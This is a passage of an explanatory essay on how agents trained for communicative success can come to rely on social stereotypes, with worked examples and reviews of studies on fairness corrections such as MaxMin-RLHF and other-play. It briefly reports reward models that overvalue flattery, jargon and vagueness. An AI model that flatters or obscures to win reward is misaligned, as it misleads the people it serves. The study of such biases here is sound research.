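Users would have trouble discovering this by asking. When simulated users who had not stated their identity asked directly what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 percent of answers. But the assumption could still affect what a model wrote. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", and it wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

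Neplenbroek and colleagues also describe earlier work in which such guesses affected how well models served people. Models gave longer and more detailed answers to users they took to be men. Their suggestions of neighborhoods and colleges were also a poorer match for where Black users really live and study than for where white users do.

None of these models had learned to guess from a reward for being understood, but such a reward could encourage it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital agent can send instructions in technical or plain language. The technical version works for 95 percent of experienced technicians and 70 percent of new ones, and the plain version does the reverse. A third version, written for everyone, works for 85 percent of both. If the agent guesses a technician's experience correctly with probability *q*, choosing a version to match the guess is better when

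0.95*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*) > 0.85, which means *q* > 0.6

If an agent used a technician's gender or accent to guess which version of a message to send, and guessed right 80 percent of the time, it would succeed with 90 percent of its messages. Sending everyone the same version would succeed with 85 percent, so training on success alone would favor guessing. But the technicians it misjudged would understand only 70 percent of its messages.

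This example doesn't depend on penalizing the agent for using more words or strokes. The argument that success alone doesn't favor stereotypes holds only if the agent has a message that works at least as well without one, such as mentioning the lanyard. When the best message depends on the listener and the agent knows little about them, a stereotype can raise average success while making the agent harder to understand for people who don't fit it. The agent could avoid this by asking about the technician's experience or learning from the first few deliveries.

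### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on whether people understand it and then measured how much it uses social stereotypes. Researchers have studied each part separately.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) uses a game to train a speaker model. The speaker reads a passage and summarizes it for a listener, who has to answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The speaker's reward depends on how accurate and complete the answer is, but the speaker also has to balance thoroughness against brevity.

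This reward is close to the one in question, and a stereotype could affect it. Suppose a passage is about a nurse, and the listener may be asked whether the nurse is a man or a woman. If the listener assumes that nurses are women, the speaker can save space by mentioning gender only when the nurse is a man, as people do when they say "male nurse." But the game was designed to study language learning and doesn't measure social stereotypes.

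The speaker in the photograph games came closer in another way, because the researchers tested it with people. But it had learned from a listener model, and they didn't check its messages for stereotypes either.

Cai and colleagues trained a video model with different rewards and then counted the women and men in its output. But those rewards came from people's preferences, and people didn't have to understand anything from the videos to give a preference.

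## Can coordination create stereotypes that were not there before?

Most of the stereotypes discussed so far came from people, or from text and pictures that people made. But agents can develop their own stereotypes while learning to coordinate. In one set of experiments, a modest difference between groups grew into a strong expectation, agents changed their behavior to fit it, and the pattern continued after the difference was gone.

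### A buyer that has to guess

*Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which agents gather wood or stone and sell it to a single buyer. A sale goes through only if the buyer correctly predicts which one the agent has brought. Choppers succeed 75 percent of the time when they try to gather wood and 25 percent when they try to gather stone, and miners have the reverse rates. A third kind of agent is good at building houses, which doesn't involve the buyer. The buyer and each of the agents are separate neural networks that learn from rewards. An agent earns a point for selling two units. The buyer gains a point for each sale and loses one for each wrong prediction.

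The buyer sees only a 16-digit binary code that identifies the agent. When the researchers assigned these codes at random, the buyer had to learn about each agent separately. With 300 agents, its predictions eventually matched the agents' skills 95 percent of the time.

The researchers then turned three of the digits into a group label. In one group, for example, half of the agents were choppers, a quarter were miners and a quarter were builders. The full code still identified each agent, so the buyer could have learned everyone's skills as before. But it learned the label first and came to expect wood from most of the group, including many of the miners. The miners then began to gather and sell more wood. Agents with their group's minority skill used that skill 21 percentage points less often when gathering and 11 points less often when selling than agents in the market without labels.

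This complicates the argument that a reward for success alone doesn't favor stereotypes. The buyer faced no penalty for reading the whole code, which had proved very reliable when there was no label to learn. It came to rely on the label instead because it could learn the label sooner, so slow learning had much the same effect here as the penalty for strokes had in the nurse icon example.

In small populations, the buyer mostly predicted that minority agents would act on their own skills, but with 600 agents, its predictions about them were almost entirely stereotyped. Learning about 600 individuals takes much longer than learning about 30, but a label is no harder to learn in a large group. A hospital agent that serves one ward might therefore get to know its nurses before it starts to stereotype them, while an agent that serves a chain of hospitals might not.

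### Why a miner sells wood

The agents couldn't have believed the stereotype, because they never saw their own labels. Each one observed only its stock of coins, wood and stone. A simple calculation with the researchers' numbers shows why a miner might still change its behavior. If the miner ignores houses and never buys anything, the average number of turns it needs per sale is

2/s + 1/b

where *s* is its chance of success each time it tries to gather the resource, and *b* is the chance that the buyer expects that resource. A failed sale wastes a turn, but the miner keeps its goods and can try again. The table assumes that the buyer has one firm expectation, which it follows 95 percent of the time.

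| What the miner sells | What the buyer expects | Turns per sale | Points in 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Stone | 3.7 | 54 |
| Wood | Wood | 9.1 | 22 |
| Stone | Wood | 22.7 | 9 |

Once the buyer expects wood, the miner more than doubles its earnings by switching to wood. It still earns less than half what it could earn from a buyer that knew its skill. Selling wood becomes the better choice when the buyer expects wood more than about 85 percent of the time.

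A buyer that has learned only the label will tend to go past that point. If two thirds of sellers bring wood, a buyer that predicts wood two thirds of the time is right in 56 percent of cases, while one that always predicts wood is right in 67 percent. The reward therefore pushes the buyer from moderately expecting wood toward near certainty. As miners switch to wood, the buyer makes fewer mistakes, so it has less and less reason to learn which agents are miners.

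### After the difference is gone

Gelpí and colleagues next replaced the agents, a fifth at a time, with untrained newcomers. In each labeled group, as many newcomers were good at mining as at chopping, so the label gradually stopped carrying any information about skill. But the stereotyped behavior grew stronger. Once all the original agents were gone, agents whose skills didn't fit the label mostly gathered the resource they were bad at gathering and sold the two resources about equally often.

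The researchers then replaced the buyer too. The new buyer had never seen a group whose skills differed, but it learned the old stereotype from what the agents brought. This resembles the chains in which students passed on traits of aliens, except that the pattern there came from forgetting, while rewards maintained it here.

The stereotype helped some agents. With labels, majority agents earned an average of 1.36 points more than agents in the market without labels, while minority agents earned 3.62 points less. There were two majority agents for each minority agent, but their combined gain of 2.72 points didn't make up for the minority agent's loss. The average reward across the whole population fell by only 0.13 points, so a developer who tracked only that average could easily have missed the harm.

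By the end of the replacements, the average had fallen by another 1.39 points. This makes sense, because the label now misrepresented half of the choppers and miners instead of a third. The stereotype had barely hurt the group at first but did much more harm after the replacements, and the agents still kept it, even though each was trying to earn more.

These results depend on a real difference at the start, since no stereotype appeared when the codes were random. The market therefore shows how coordination can exaggerate and preserve a difference, but not how a stereotype could arise between groups that were the same all along.

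### People in the same market

The researchers also had 447 people play the game online, some as sellers and some as the buyer. The sellers all had skills that didn't fit their group's label. Their odds of selling what they were good at gathering were about a tenth as high when the buyer expected the wrong resource from them as when the buyer expected the right one. They also conformed more as the game went on.

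People who played the buyer saw aliens with body colors that marked their group and name tags that identified them individually. They quickly came to rely on color. After all the agents had been replaced, these players overestimated the share of a group's members who had its supposed skill by 19 percentage points. They had seen only what the aliens sold, and took it as evidence of what the aliens were good at.

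Neither players' support for the existing social system nor their preference for hierarchy between groups meaningfully predicted how much they stereotyped. Players who scored higher on a scale of concern for social justice distinguished less between majority and minority aliens, but only because they made more mistakes about the majority. They were no better at predicting the minority. When asked about the aliens' world, 41 percent of players called it somewhat or very fair and only 13 percent called it unfair.

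This is good evidence that people will go along with such a pattern without wanting to keep anyone down, but weaker evidence that they would create one. Everyone's partners replayed behavior recorded from the earlier simulation, so nothing a person did could change what the partner expected. The buyers also made just 150 predictions about a population of 300 aliens, so they had little chance to learn about individuals even if they wanted to.

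### Behavioral confirmation

Psychologists call this kind of process behavioral confirmation. One person's expectations shape how they treat another, who then starts to act as expected. In the market, agents conformed because acting otherwise went unrewarded. *On the self-perpetuating nature of stereotypes about women and men* (Skrypnek and Snyder, 1982) is a classic demonstration in which men and women who didn't know each other negotiated in pairs over who would do which tasks, some stereotypically masculine and some feminine. The partners couldn't see each other, and the researchers controlled what each man heard about his partner's sex. Men who thought their partner was a man gave her more of the masculine tasks. In the next set of tasks, these women chose more masculine tasks for themselves.

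The women's own choices seemed to confirm what their partners believed, just as a miner's sales of wood confirmed the buyer's expectation. *The Vicious Cycle Linking Stereotypes and Social Roles* describes a similar loop in society. People associate a group with the qualities of the jobs its members usually do, and this stereotype makes it harder for members to move into other kinds of jobs.

Researchers dispute how strong the effect is outside such experiments. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, by the psychologist Lee Jussim, reports that several classic studies of expectations failed to replicate, and that meta-analyses consistently find effects that are small or at best moderate. Jussim also argues that people's perceptions of one another are mostly accurate. Some of that accuracy could come from behavioral confirmation, because a buyer whose expectations have changed the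 miners' behavior also makes accurate predictions. But if the effects are usually small, they can explain only a small part of the accuracy.

The simulated miners could resist an expectation only by continuing to offer stone to a buyer that expected wood. People can also look for another partner, refuse, or explain what they would rather do.

### Categories that settle who does what

Game theory models show how a stereotype could arise between identical groups. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) surveys models in which two people have to take different roles to succeed. In an invented example, two hospital workers have to get a pump to a patient, and one must carry it while the other does the paperwork. If both choose the same job, neither gets any points. Each cell gives the first worker's points, then the second's.

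| | Second worker carries | Second worker does paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| First worker carries | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| First worker does paperwork | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If all the workers look alike and meet at random, they have no way to tell who should do what. Suppose a share *p* of them choose the paperwork. A worker who carries then gets *p* points on average, and one who does paperwork gets 2(1 − *p*). Workers will keep switching to whichever job gives more points until the two are equal, which happens when *p* is two thirds. Everyone then averages 0.67 points, and pairs choose different jobs only 44 percent of the time.

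Now suppose half of the workers are women and half are men, and in mixed pairs the women always carry. Every mixed pair succeeds, and the man gets 2 points while the woman gets 1. A woman who tried to do the paperwork would get nothing, because her partner would be doing it too. The convention is unfair to her, but her 1 point is more than the 0.67 she would get without it, so she has reason to follow it.

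The opposite convention, in which men carry the pumps, would work just as well. A review of O'Connor's book *The Origins of Unfairness* notes that any gendered division of labor is arbitrary in this sense. But once everyone follows the convention, "women carry the pumps" becomes a true generalization, and an observer might well conclude that women are better at carrying pumps or like it more.

Categories can also determine how people divide money or goods. In one game that O'Connor describes, two people each demand 3, 5 or 7 units out of 10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. When everyone looks alike, populations usually settle on 5 each. With two visible groups, one often ends up demanding 7 and the other 3. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) found that unequal rewards for equal contributions were much more likely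 to emerge than equal ones in its simple models.

A smaller group is often at a disadvantage. If 10 percent of workers are men, a man meets women far more often than a woman meets men, so he learns sooner how to deal with the other group. In bargaining, the smaller group often learns to make safe, low demands, and the larger group then learns to take advantage of this. The smaller group can instead gain the advantage in games where a high demand is the better choice.

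O'Connor lists three conditions for inequity to emerge this way: people recognize social categories, treat others differently because of them, and learn to do what benefits themselves. An AI agent could meet all three if it can detect a person's gender and learns from rewards. However, categories help partners coordinate only if the partners belong to different ones. A comment on LessWrong's *Book Review* of O'Connor's book gives the example of ballroom dancing, where "men lead, women follow" is useless to two women who want to dance together. Similarly, two women in the hospital would still have to work out who carries the pump.

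### Populations of language models

Groups of language models can also develop preferences that are hard to see in a single model. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each game, two random copies each picked a letter from a list. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see a record of its last five games, but the prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group. Each population still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds of many paired games each.

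When the only options were Q and M, new copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 51 percent of the time, which was not statistically different from an even split. But by their third game, copies chose M 56 percent of the time, and the populations tended to settle on M. This happened because of how the model responded to its record of earlier games. A copy that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 percent of the time in the next game. With the letters swapped in its record, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Copies that had met more Ms then became more likely to play M, so the small difference grew.

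So the bias already existed in how a single copy responded to its record. A developer could have found it by giving one copy different records and comparing its answers, but not by testing the copy with no record. Similarly, a test of the hospital agent's first message might miss a preference for the female figure that appears after a few failed deliveries.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may just be repeating what they have read about such games. When they described the rules to 14 models, most recognized a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that this knowledge gives a model no reason to prefer either Q or M. The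 objection therefore makes the models' agreement less surprising but doesn't explain their collective bias. The models' uneven responses to Q and M could still come from their training.

Letters have no social meaning, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the game with pairs of words such as "man" and "woman" in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). They measured how each of four models responded to every possible record and used these responses to simulate populations of many sizes. Playing together could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where there had been none. When the choice was between "her" and "his," populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his," although single copies of all four had nearly the same preferences. Outcomes were more predictable in larger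 populations. With "White" and "African," the share of GPT-4o populations that settled on "African" rose with population size, from 63 percent to 100 percent.

A similar pattern appears in newer models, including GPT-5 mini. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that in larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less.

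None of this shows that the models formed a stereotype. The words in the naming game didn't refer to anyone, so agreeing on "woman" didn't imply any belief about women. Llama populations settled on "gay" over "straight," but that doesn't show how Llama would describe a gay person. The experiments do show that a group can settle firmly on one of two equally useful signals for reasons that testing a single new copy wouldn't reveal. If the options were a female and a male figure for "nurse," the agents could settle on either one.

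### What a message would change

The buyer in Gelpí and colleagues' market resembles a listener, because it has to work out what an agent has brought, much as the technician has to work out whom "the nurse" refers to. Both sides gain from a correct guess. But a miner can respond to the buyer by bringing wood instead of stone, while a male nurse doesn't become a surgeon because a technician takes him for one. Behavioral confirmation can affect communication only if the people described can change something in response.

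Coordination can sometimes create new stereotypes. In the nurse icon example, technicians who saw the female figure found male nurses only 22 percent of the time. Suppose the men get tired of waiting and have their pumps sent to female colleagues instead. The figure's success rate would rise from 85 to 92 percent, and it would outperform the tool whenever the penalty per stroke exceeded 0.015, compared with 0.05 before. The agent would have more reason to keep the stereotyped figure, and anyone reading its delivery records could conclude that nearly everyone who needed a pump was a woman. The men would have to collect their pumps from someone else.

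Another important difference is that the agents in the market had no way to say what they had brought. Gelpí and colleagues acknowledge that letting agents announce this in advance would seem to solve the problem trivially, but they left it out to represent situations in which people know little about each other beyond a social category. Because the agents couldn't send messages, the results can't directly show that a reward for clear messages would produce stereotypes.

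Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that an agent can spend *t* extra turns per sale to announce what it has brought, and that the buyer always believes it. A miner in a group that the buyer associates with wood would need 3.67 + *t* turns to sell stone, compared with 9.05 to sell wood without an announcement, so it would announce its stone if *t* were less than about 5.4. A chopper in the same group needs 3.72 turns without an announcement, so it would make one only if *t* were less than about 0.05.

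For any cost between those two values, the miners would go back to selling stone, and the buyer would no longer see a group in which almost everyone sold wood. That would break the loop of behavioral confirmation. But the buyer would still assume that an agent that announced nothing had brought wood, and only the miners would pay for announcements.

The calculation also assumes that the buyer understands the announcement. Agents without a shared language would have to learn what the announcement meant, and a buyer that already predicted well from the label would gain little by learning it. An announcement might therefore work much better if agents could use it from the start than if developers added it after the stereotype had formed. Agents that already use human words wouldn't have this problem, since they would know what "stone" means. No one appears to have run the market experiment with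 either learned signals or human words.

Messages could also replace the unfair convention about carrying pumps. The woman and the man could toss a coin and agree on the result, which would give each of them an average of 1.5 points. But the convention already gives a mixed pair 3 points in total, so the coin toss would only move half a point from him to her. Agents rewarded for their average points minus a penalty for talking would therefore do better with the unfair convention, however small the penalty.

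## Keeping messages clear without stereotypes, and what it costs

Developers who reward agents for average success minus a penalty for their messages can add other factors to the reward. They can instead keep the reward as it is and change how agents and people communicate, for example by letting a technician ask questions.

### Changing the reward

In the nurse icon example, a charge of 0.06 per stroke led the agent to draw the female figure instead of the tool. The simplest correction is a penalty on stereotyped cues:

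score = success − *k* × strokes − *λ* × *s*

Here *s* is 1 if the cue is stereotyped and 0 if it isn't, and *λ* is the size of the penalty. The agent switches to the tool when *λ* is above 2*k* − 0.10, which is 0.02 when *k* is 0.06. The switch raises average success from 0.85 to 0.95 and adds two strokes to each message.

Drawing the figure gets 10 more of every 100 deliveries to arrive, about 7 for men and 3 for women, but takes 200 extra strokes. When developers deduct 0.06 per stroke, those strokes cancel out the reward for 12 deliveries, which is more than the 10 gained. The agent therefore had reason to draw the figure only before they added the penalty.

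With a penalty, someone has to decide which cues are stereotyped, and the agent may find a cue that nobody thought of. If it can't draw a woman, it might color its icon pink. Developers can avoid judging cues by setting a minimum level of success, or floor, *f*:

maximize the average score, provided that success ≥ *f* for every group

The female figure works for men only 22 percent of the time, so any minimum success rate for each group above 22 percent rules it out. The tool meets any minimum up to 95 percent. But to apply a minimum, the developers need to know which group each nurse belongs to and have enough data on small groups such as men, who account for only 10 of every 100 deliveries.

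They could also do without a floor and train the agent for whichever group it serves worst:

maximize the lowest value of (success − *k* × strokes) in any group

The lowest value in the figure is 0.16, for men, while the tool scores 0.77 for everyone. Under this worst-off rule, only the lowest-scoring group counts, so a tiny gain for men would justify a large loss for women.

### When fairness costs success

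The tool helps only if there is time to draw it. Suppose the agent has time for a single stroke, and the only neutral icon it can draw is a letter N, which technicians read correctly 60 percent of the time whoever the nurse is. Switching from the female figure to the N is fairer, but it lowers average success from 0.85 to 0.60. Out of 100 deliveries, 4 more reach men, whom the female figure had harmed most, but about 29 fewer reach women.

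The worst-off rule still chooses the N, because 60 percent is better than 22. A penalty on stereotyped cues changes the agent's choice only if it is larger than 0.25. Unlike the worst-off rule, a penalty therefore lets developers limit how much success they give up.

An intermediate floor is possible if the agent may alternate between icons. To give men a 40 percent chance of getting their deliveries, the agent would have to draw the N 47 percent of the time, and average success would be 0.73.

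Fairness to listeners can have a price too. Suppose four fifths of technicians belong to a majority that grew up with films in which nurses wear white caps. A drawing of a cap works for 85 percent of them but only 50 percent of the other technicians, while a drawing of a syringe works for 75 percent of everyone. On average, the cap succeeds

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78

of the time, compared with 0.75 for the syringe. A reward for average success favors the cap, while the worst-off rule, or any floor between 0.50 and 0.75, favors the syringe. Out of 100 messages, the syringe costs the majority 8 successes and gains the minority 5. If the minority made up more than about 29 percent of technicians, the average would favor the syringe as well, so the choice can depend on who happens to take part in training.

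A signal can be fair to listeners without being fair to the people it describes. If technicians from every background read the female figure the same way, the figure is fair to the technicians but still unfair to the male nurses. Developers who want both kinds of fairness would have to check each combination of nurse and technician, with less data for each.

### Training for the worst-served raters

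Researchers have tested similar rules on people's preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from the problem that a single reward model learns a weighted average of what different groups of raters want. They prove that the resulting loss for a group is at least proportional to

*ε* × (1 − *η*)

where *η* is the group's share of the raters and *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the highest guaranteed loss.

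In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the first group's choices 67 percent of the time and the second group's 70 percent of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 72 percent for the first group and fell to 42 percent for the second.

Their alternative doesn't require knowing in advance which group a rater belongs to. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats the assignment and retraining. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated raters correctly. It then trains the chat model, at each step using the reward for the group that currently scores lowest.

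The table shows, for three pairs of groups, how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's when judging by each group's preferences. In the last row, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off rule | 58% and 60% | 55% and 56% | 58% and 56% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56% and 52% | 54% and 54% | 56% and 53% |
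| Single reward, ten to one | 55% and 45% | 54% and 46% | 56% and 45% |

The middle row is the fairest comparison for the worst-off rule, because both had equal numbers of raters from each group. Both groups did better under the worst-off rule in all three pairs, but most of the differences are small, and the test used only 50 prompts.

Some of the groups' wishes may also have been easy to combine. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80 percent of the raters wanted positive reviews and 20 percent wanted short ones, and the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. Wishes are harder to combine when an icon has to be a female figure for one group and something else for another.

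More recently, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) also reported gains without an overall loss from keeping groups with different preferences separate while training the reward model. Overall accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The setting was controlled and lacked the noise of real ratings.

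Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limit the gap between groups directly. Their reward model minimizes

prediction error + *λ* × (amount by which the gap exceeds the limit)

The training adjusts *λ*, raising it while the gap is too large, so developers choose the gap they will accept instead of guessing the right penalty. In a test on census employment data, the gap between groups in average predicted probability fell from 3.7 points to 0.7. Accuracy went from 87.7 to 88.9 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Choi and colleagues also report that the method reduced bias in several language models while maintaining or improving their quality.

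An agent can meet a limit on the gap by serving everyone equally badly, a weakness that a floor doesn't have. The letter N and the tool both have a gap of zero, although the tool works for 35 percent more of the deliveries to each group.

### What fairness costs a team

A model of cooperation shows how the trade-off can depend on the difficulty of the task. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) trained three simulated pursuers to catch an evader. The pursuers shared the reward for every capture and learned to divide the work unequally. Two herded the evader toward the third, which made most of the captures. The researchers counted this as unfair because an agent's identity predicted how much it contributed to the reward.

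One remedy was to give all three pursuers the same policy, so that any of them would do the same thing in the same position. Captures were then spread much more evenly among them, but the team could no longer assign roles. Its success dropped sharply once the pursuers' speed fell below about 90 percent of the evader's.

The other remedy was a penalty for acting differently:

objective = team reward − *λ* × average of [1 − cos(difference between two pursuers' directions)]

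The term in brackets is 0 when two pursuers head the same way and 2 when they head in opposite directions. With this version, fairness reduced the team's success little or not at all until the pursuers' speed fell to about 80 percent of the evader's. Below that speed, success fell quickly when *λ* was large, and with *λ* at 1 the team did even worse than with identical policies.

The unconstrained team also scored as fair at very low speeds, but Grupen and colleagues point out that this was only because its agents rarely caught anything and so failed equally.

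The nurse icon example follows the same pattern. Avoiding the stereotype raises the agent's success when it has time for three strokes but lowers it by 0.25 when it has time for only one. But the pursuers sent no messages and worked with no people, so the experiment can't show at what point avoiding stereotypes would switch from lowering success to raising it in communication.

### Corrections that go too far or miss something

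Developers can also correct the reward model with examples. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that overvalued features such as jargon and vagueness. They took pairs of answers without a given feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it, and trained the reward models to prefer the chosen answer over the rewritten one.

On average, the models' disagreement with the majority of human raters fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It fell most for vagueness, by 23 points. The gap between how often the models and people preferred the exaggerated answers shrank from 20.5 points to 10. The models' scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

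But disagreement rose for two features, from 13 to 17 percent for lists and from 41 to 44 percent for flattery. Before the training, the models had not favored these features more than people did, so the training overcorrected.

These are biases of style, and the method might work differently for social stereotypes. Developers could pair a message that identifies a nurse by lanyard with one that relies on a stereotype, and train the reward model to prefer the first. An overcorrected agent might then avoid the word "woman" altogether. That would be a mistake when one woman and one man are standing at the desk, because "the woman" would identify her by what the technician can see, without assuming anything about nurses.

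*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes a related problem. If demographic traits correlate with features a model needs for its task, a strong enough penalty can remove useful information along with the bias. The paper reports that this happened in its experiments as the penalty grew.

A correction can also do what it was designed to do and make something else worse. In *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) tested a captioning model called NIC+Equalizer, which its developers had trained to choose words like "woman" and "man" by looking at the person in the picture rather than the surroundings. The model's gender error rate was 7.7 percent with this training and 12.9 percent without it.

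But the rest of the captions revealed more about the person's gender. Hirota and colleagues tested nine models on a bias score like the one for longer captions, where a score of zero means the captions are as biased as those written by people. The correction raised the model's score from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest of the nine.

They suggest that trying to get gender right made the model add other words strongly associated with that gender, even when the picture didn't show those things. For example, a model that correctly wrote "woman" might then mention a dress she wasn't wearing. The result comes from one corrected model and depends on the measure. The model improved on another measure of gender bias, and its racial bias did not increase.

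A correction based on the picture might not be enough. In two other models in the study, about 60 percent of the bias remained after the researchers covered both the person and the object most closely associated with gender, so that part must have come largely from what the models had learned about language. A hospital agent could likewise learn to send every pump to the right nurse and still fill its staff profiles with stereotypes, and a developer who checked only deliveries wouldn't notice.

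### Asking questions

Another option is to let the technician ask whom an icon means. Suppose a question and its answer raise the technician's chance of success to 95 percent. If the nurse is a man, the chance rises by 73 points, which at 0.06 per stroke would justify the effort of 12 strokes. If the nurse is a woman, it rises by 3 points, which would justify the effort of only half a stroke.

The technician can't tell these cases apart. The average gain is 10 points, worth less than two strokes, so a technician who made this comparison would rarely ask. One who takes the stereotype for granted might not realize there was anything to ask.

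If the agent has information about who the nurse is, it can add a detail without waiting for a question. Adding one only for men would take little effort on average, but it would single them out, as the phrase "male nurse" does. Adding one for everybody would take about as much effort as drawing the tool every time.

When the listener is an AI model, developers may have to teach it to ask clarifying questions, since the vision models that Riedler and colleagues tested rarely did so unprompted. A penalty for every word would also discourage these questions, so developers might want to exempt them.

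### Knowing the listener

An agent that knows its listener can choose a cue to suit them. In the example with the cap and the syringe, it could send the cap to the majority and the syringe to the minority. It would then succeed 83 percent of the time, more often than with either cue alone, and the minority would still understand 75 percent of its messages.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an extreme case. Half of the users want one answer, the other half want another, and each answer is worth 1 to those who want it and 0 to the rest. Any policy that treats everyone the same averages 0.5, while one that answers each user according to their group averages 1. They note that chat models with user accounts already have information they could use for this, such as custom instructions and memory of earlier conversations.

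They tested the idea on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For each group, they divided the satisfaction from the best single choice by the satisfaction from the trained policy, so a lower ratio is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.28 with a method that ignored groups and 1.08 with theirs. Every group they evaluated did better with their method.

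Avoiding stereotypes mainly requires more data. The guarantee for a group depends on how many of its members take part in training, so matching the guarantee of a group that makes up 10 percent of users takes about five times as many participants overall for a group that makes up 2 percent. Knowing which group someone belongs to doesn't help if membership doesn't predict what they want.

Guessing a listener's group is riskier than knowing it, as in the example with technical and plain instructions. Even if the agent guessed correctly 90 percent of the time, minority technicians would understand only 72.5 percent of the messages, less than if it sent everyone the syringe icon. The agent could instead ask technicians which icon they prefer, but this would add one question per technician.

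Remembering individual technicians avoids sorting them into groups, but learning about each one can take several failed deliveries, as in the surgeon example, and this approach doesn't help one-time visitors. A hospital that keeps such records also has to protect them.

### Making individuals easy to identify

The solution with the smallest tradeoff may be to give the agent a better signal to use, such as the dot in the color of the nurse's lanyard. The dot allows the agent to be fair without reducing success or adding drawing time.

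Someone still has to hand out the lanyards and keep the list of colors up to date. Since the dot succeeds 10 percentage points more often than the figure, a system that cost as much as 50 failed deliveries would pay for itself after 500 deliveries. In this case the hospital pays, rather than the men or the technicians.

A cue that is fair to nurses can still be unfair to some listeners. A color-blind technician might confuse two of the dots, and a new technician might not know what the colors mean. Adding a number to each lanyard would help, but it would take another stroke or two.

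### Training with different partners

Developers can also change who the agent practices with. If all its partners share a stereotype, training will reward the agent for using it. Partners who don't share the stereotype make it less useful. In the nurse icon example, it was enough for a fifth of the technicians not to share it to make the agent choose the tool.

Other-play goes further by changing the partners artificially. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, introduced it for agents that must work with partners they have never met. The agent learns to

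maximize the average of *J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂)) over all relabelings *φ*

Here *J* is the two players' joint score, and *π*₁ and *π*₂ are their strategies. Each *φ* swaps labels that make no difference to the rules, such as the colors in a card game. A strategy that relies on a private agreement about what red means will therefore fail with most partners whose labels have been swapped.

Hu and colleagues give an example with ten levers. Two players each pull one and earn points only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and earn 1 point, but they would match a stranger trained the same way only one time in nine. Agents trained with other-play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one with a different value. This lowers their score with a familiar partner from 1 to 0.9 but raises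 their average with a stranger from 0.11 to 0.9.

The researchers also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. When agents played with partners from separate training runs, other-play raised their average score from 2.5 to 15.3 out of 25. Agents scored about 24 with the partners they had trained with, whether or not they used other-play. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.8 points with an other-play agent and 9.2 with an agent trained in the usual way.

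To apply this to stereotypes, developers could treat "woman" and "man" as interchangeable labels. Half of the agent's training partners would then take a female figure to mean the woman at the desk, and half would take it to mean the man. The figure would work no better than chance, so the agent would have to learn to mention the lanyard.

But real technicians mostly share the same association, and other-play is designed to ignore anything that stands out to people only because of their shared background. If the agent had nothing better to draw than the letter N, it would lose the full 0.25. The result also depends on what the developers count as interchangeable. If they build into the game the fact that most nurses are women, the labels are no longer interchangeable, and other-play would not remove the stereotype.

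Later work found other limits. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that other-play can leave several equally good strategies, so two agents may choose different ones. It proposes a rule for breaking ties. People often use specialized conventions, and *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that agents trained with methods like other-play fail to coordinate with partners who do.

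*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared several training methods using programs that had learned to imitate human Hanabi players from more than 100,000 two-player games between people. In the paper's scoring, a team that makes three mistakes gets zero.

| How the agent trained | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| With itself | 10.2 |
| Other-play | 13.9 |
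| With varied partners | 14.0 |
| With a model of people based on 1,858 games | 19.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 |
| With a model of people based on all the games | 22.6 |

Training with varied partners helped about as much as other-play, but it required a lot of computing. The researchers first trained 36 agents and saved four versions of each, so that the final agent could practice with all 144 versions.

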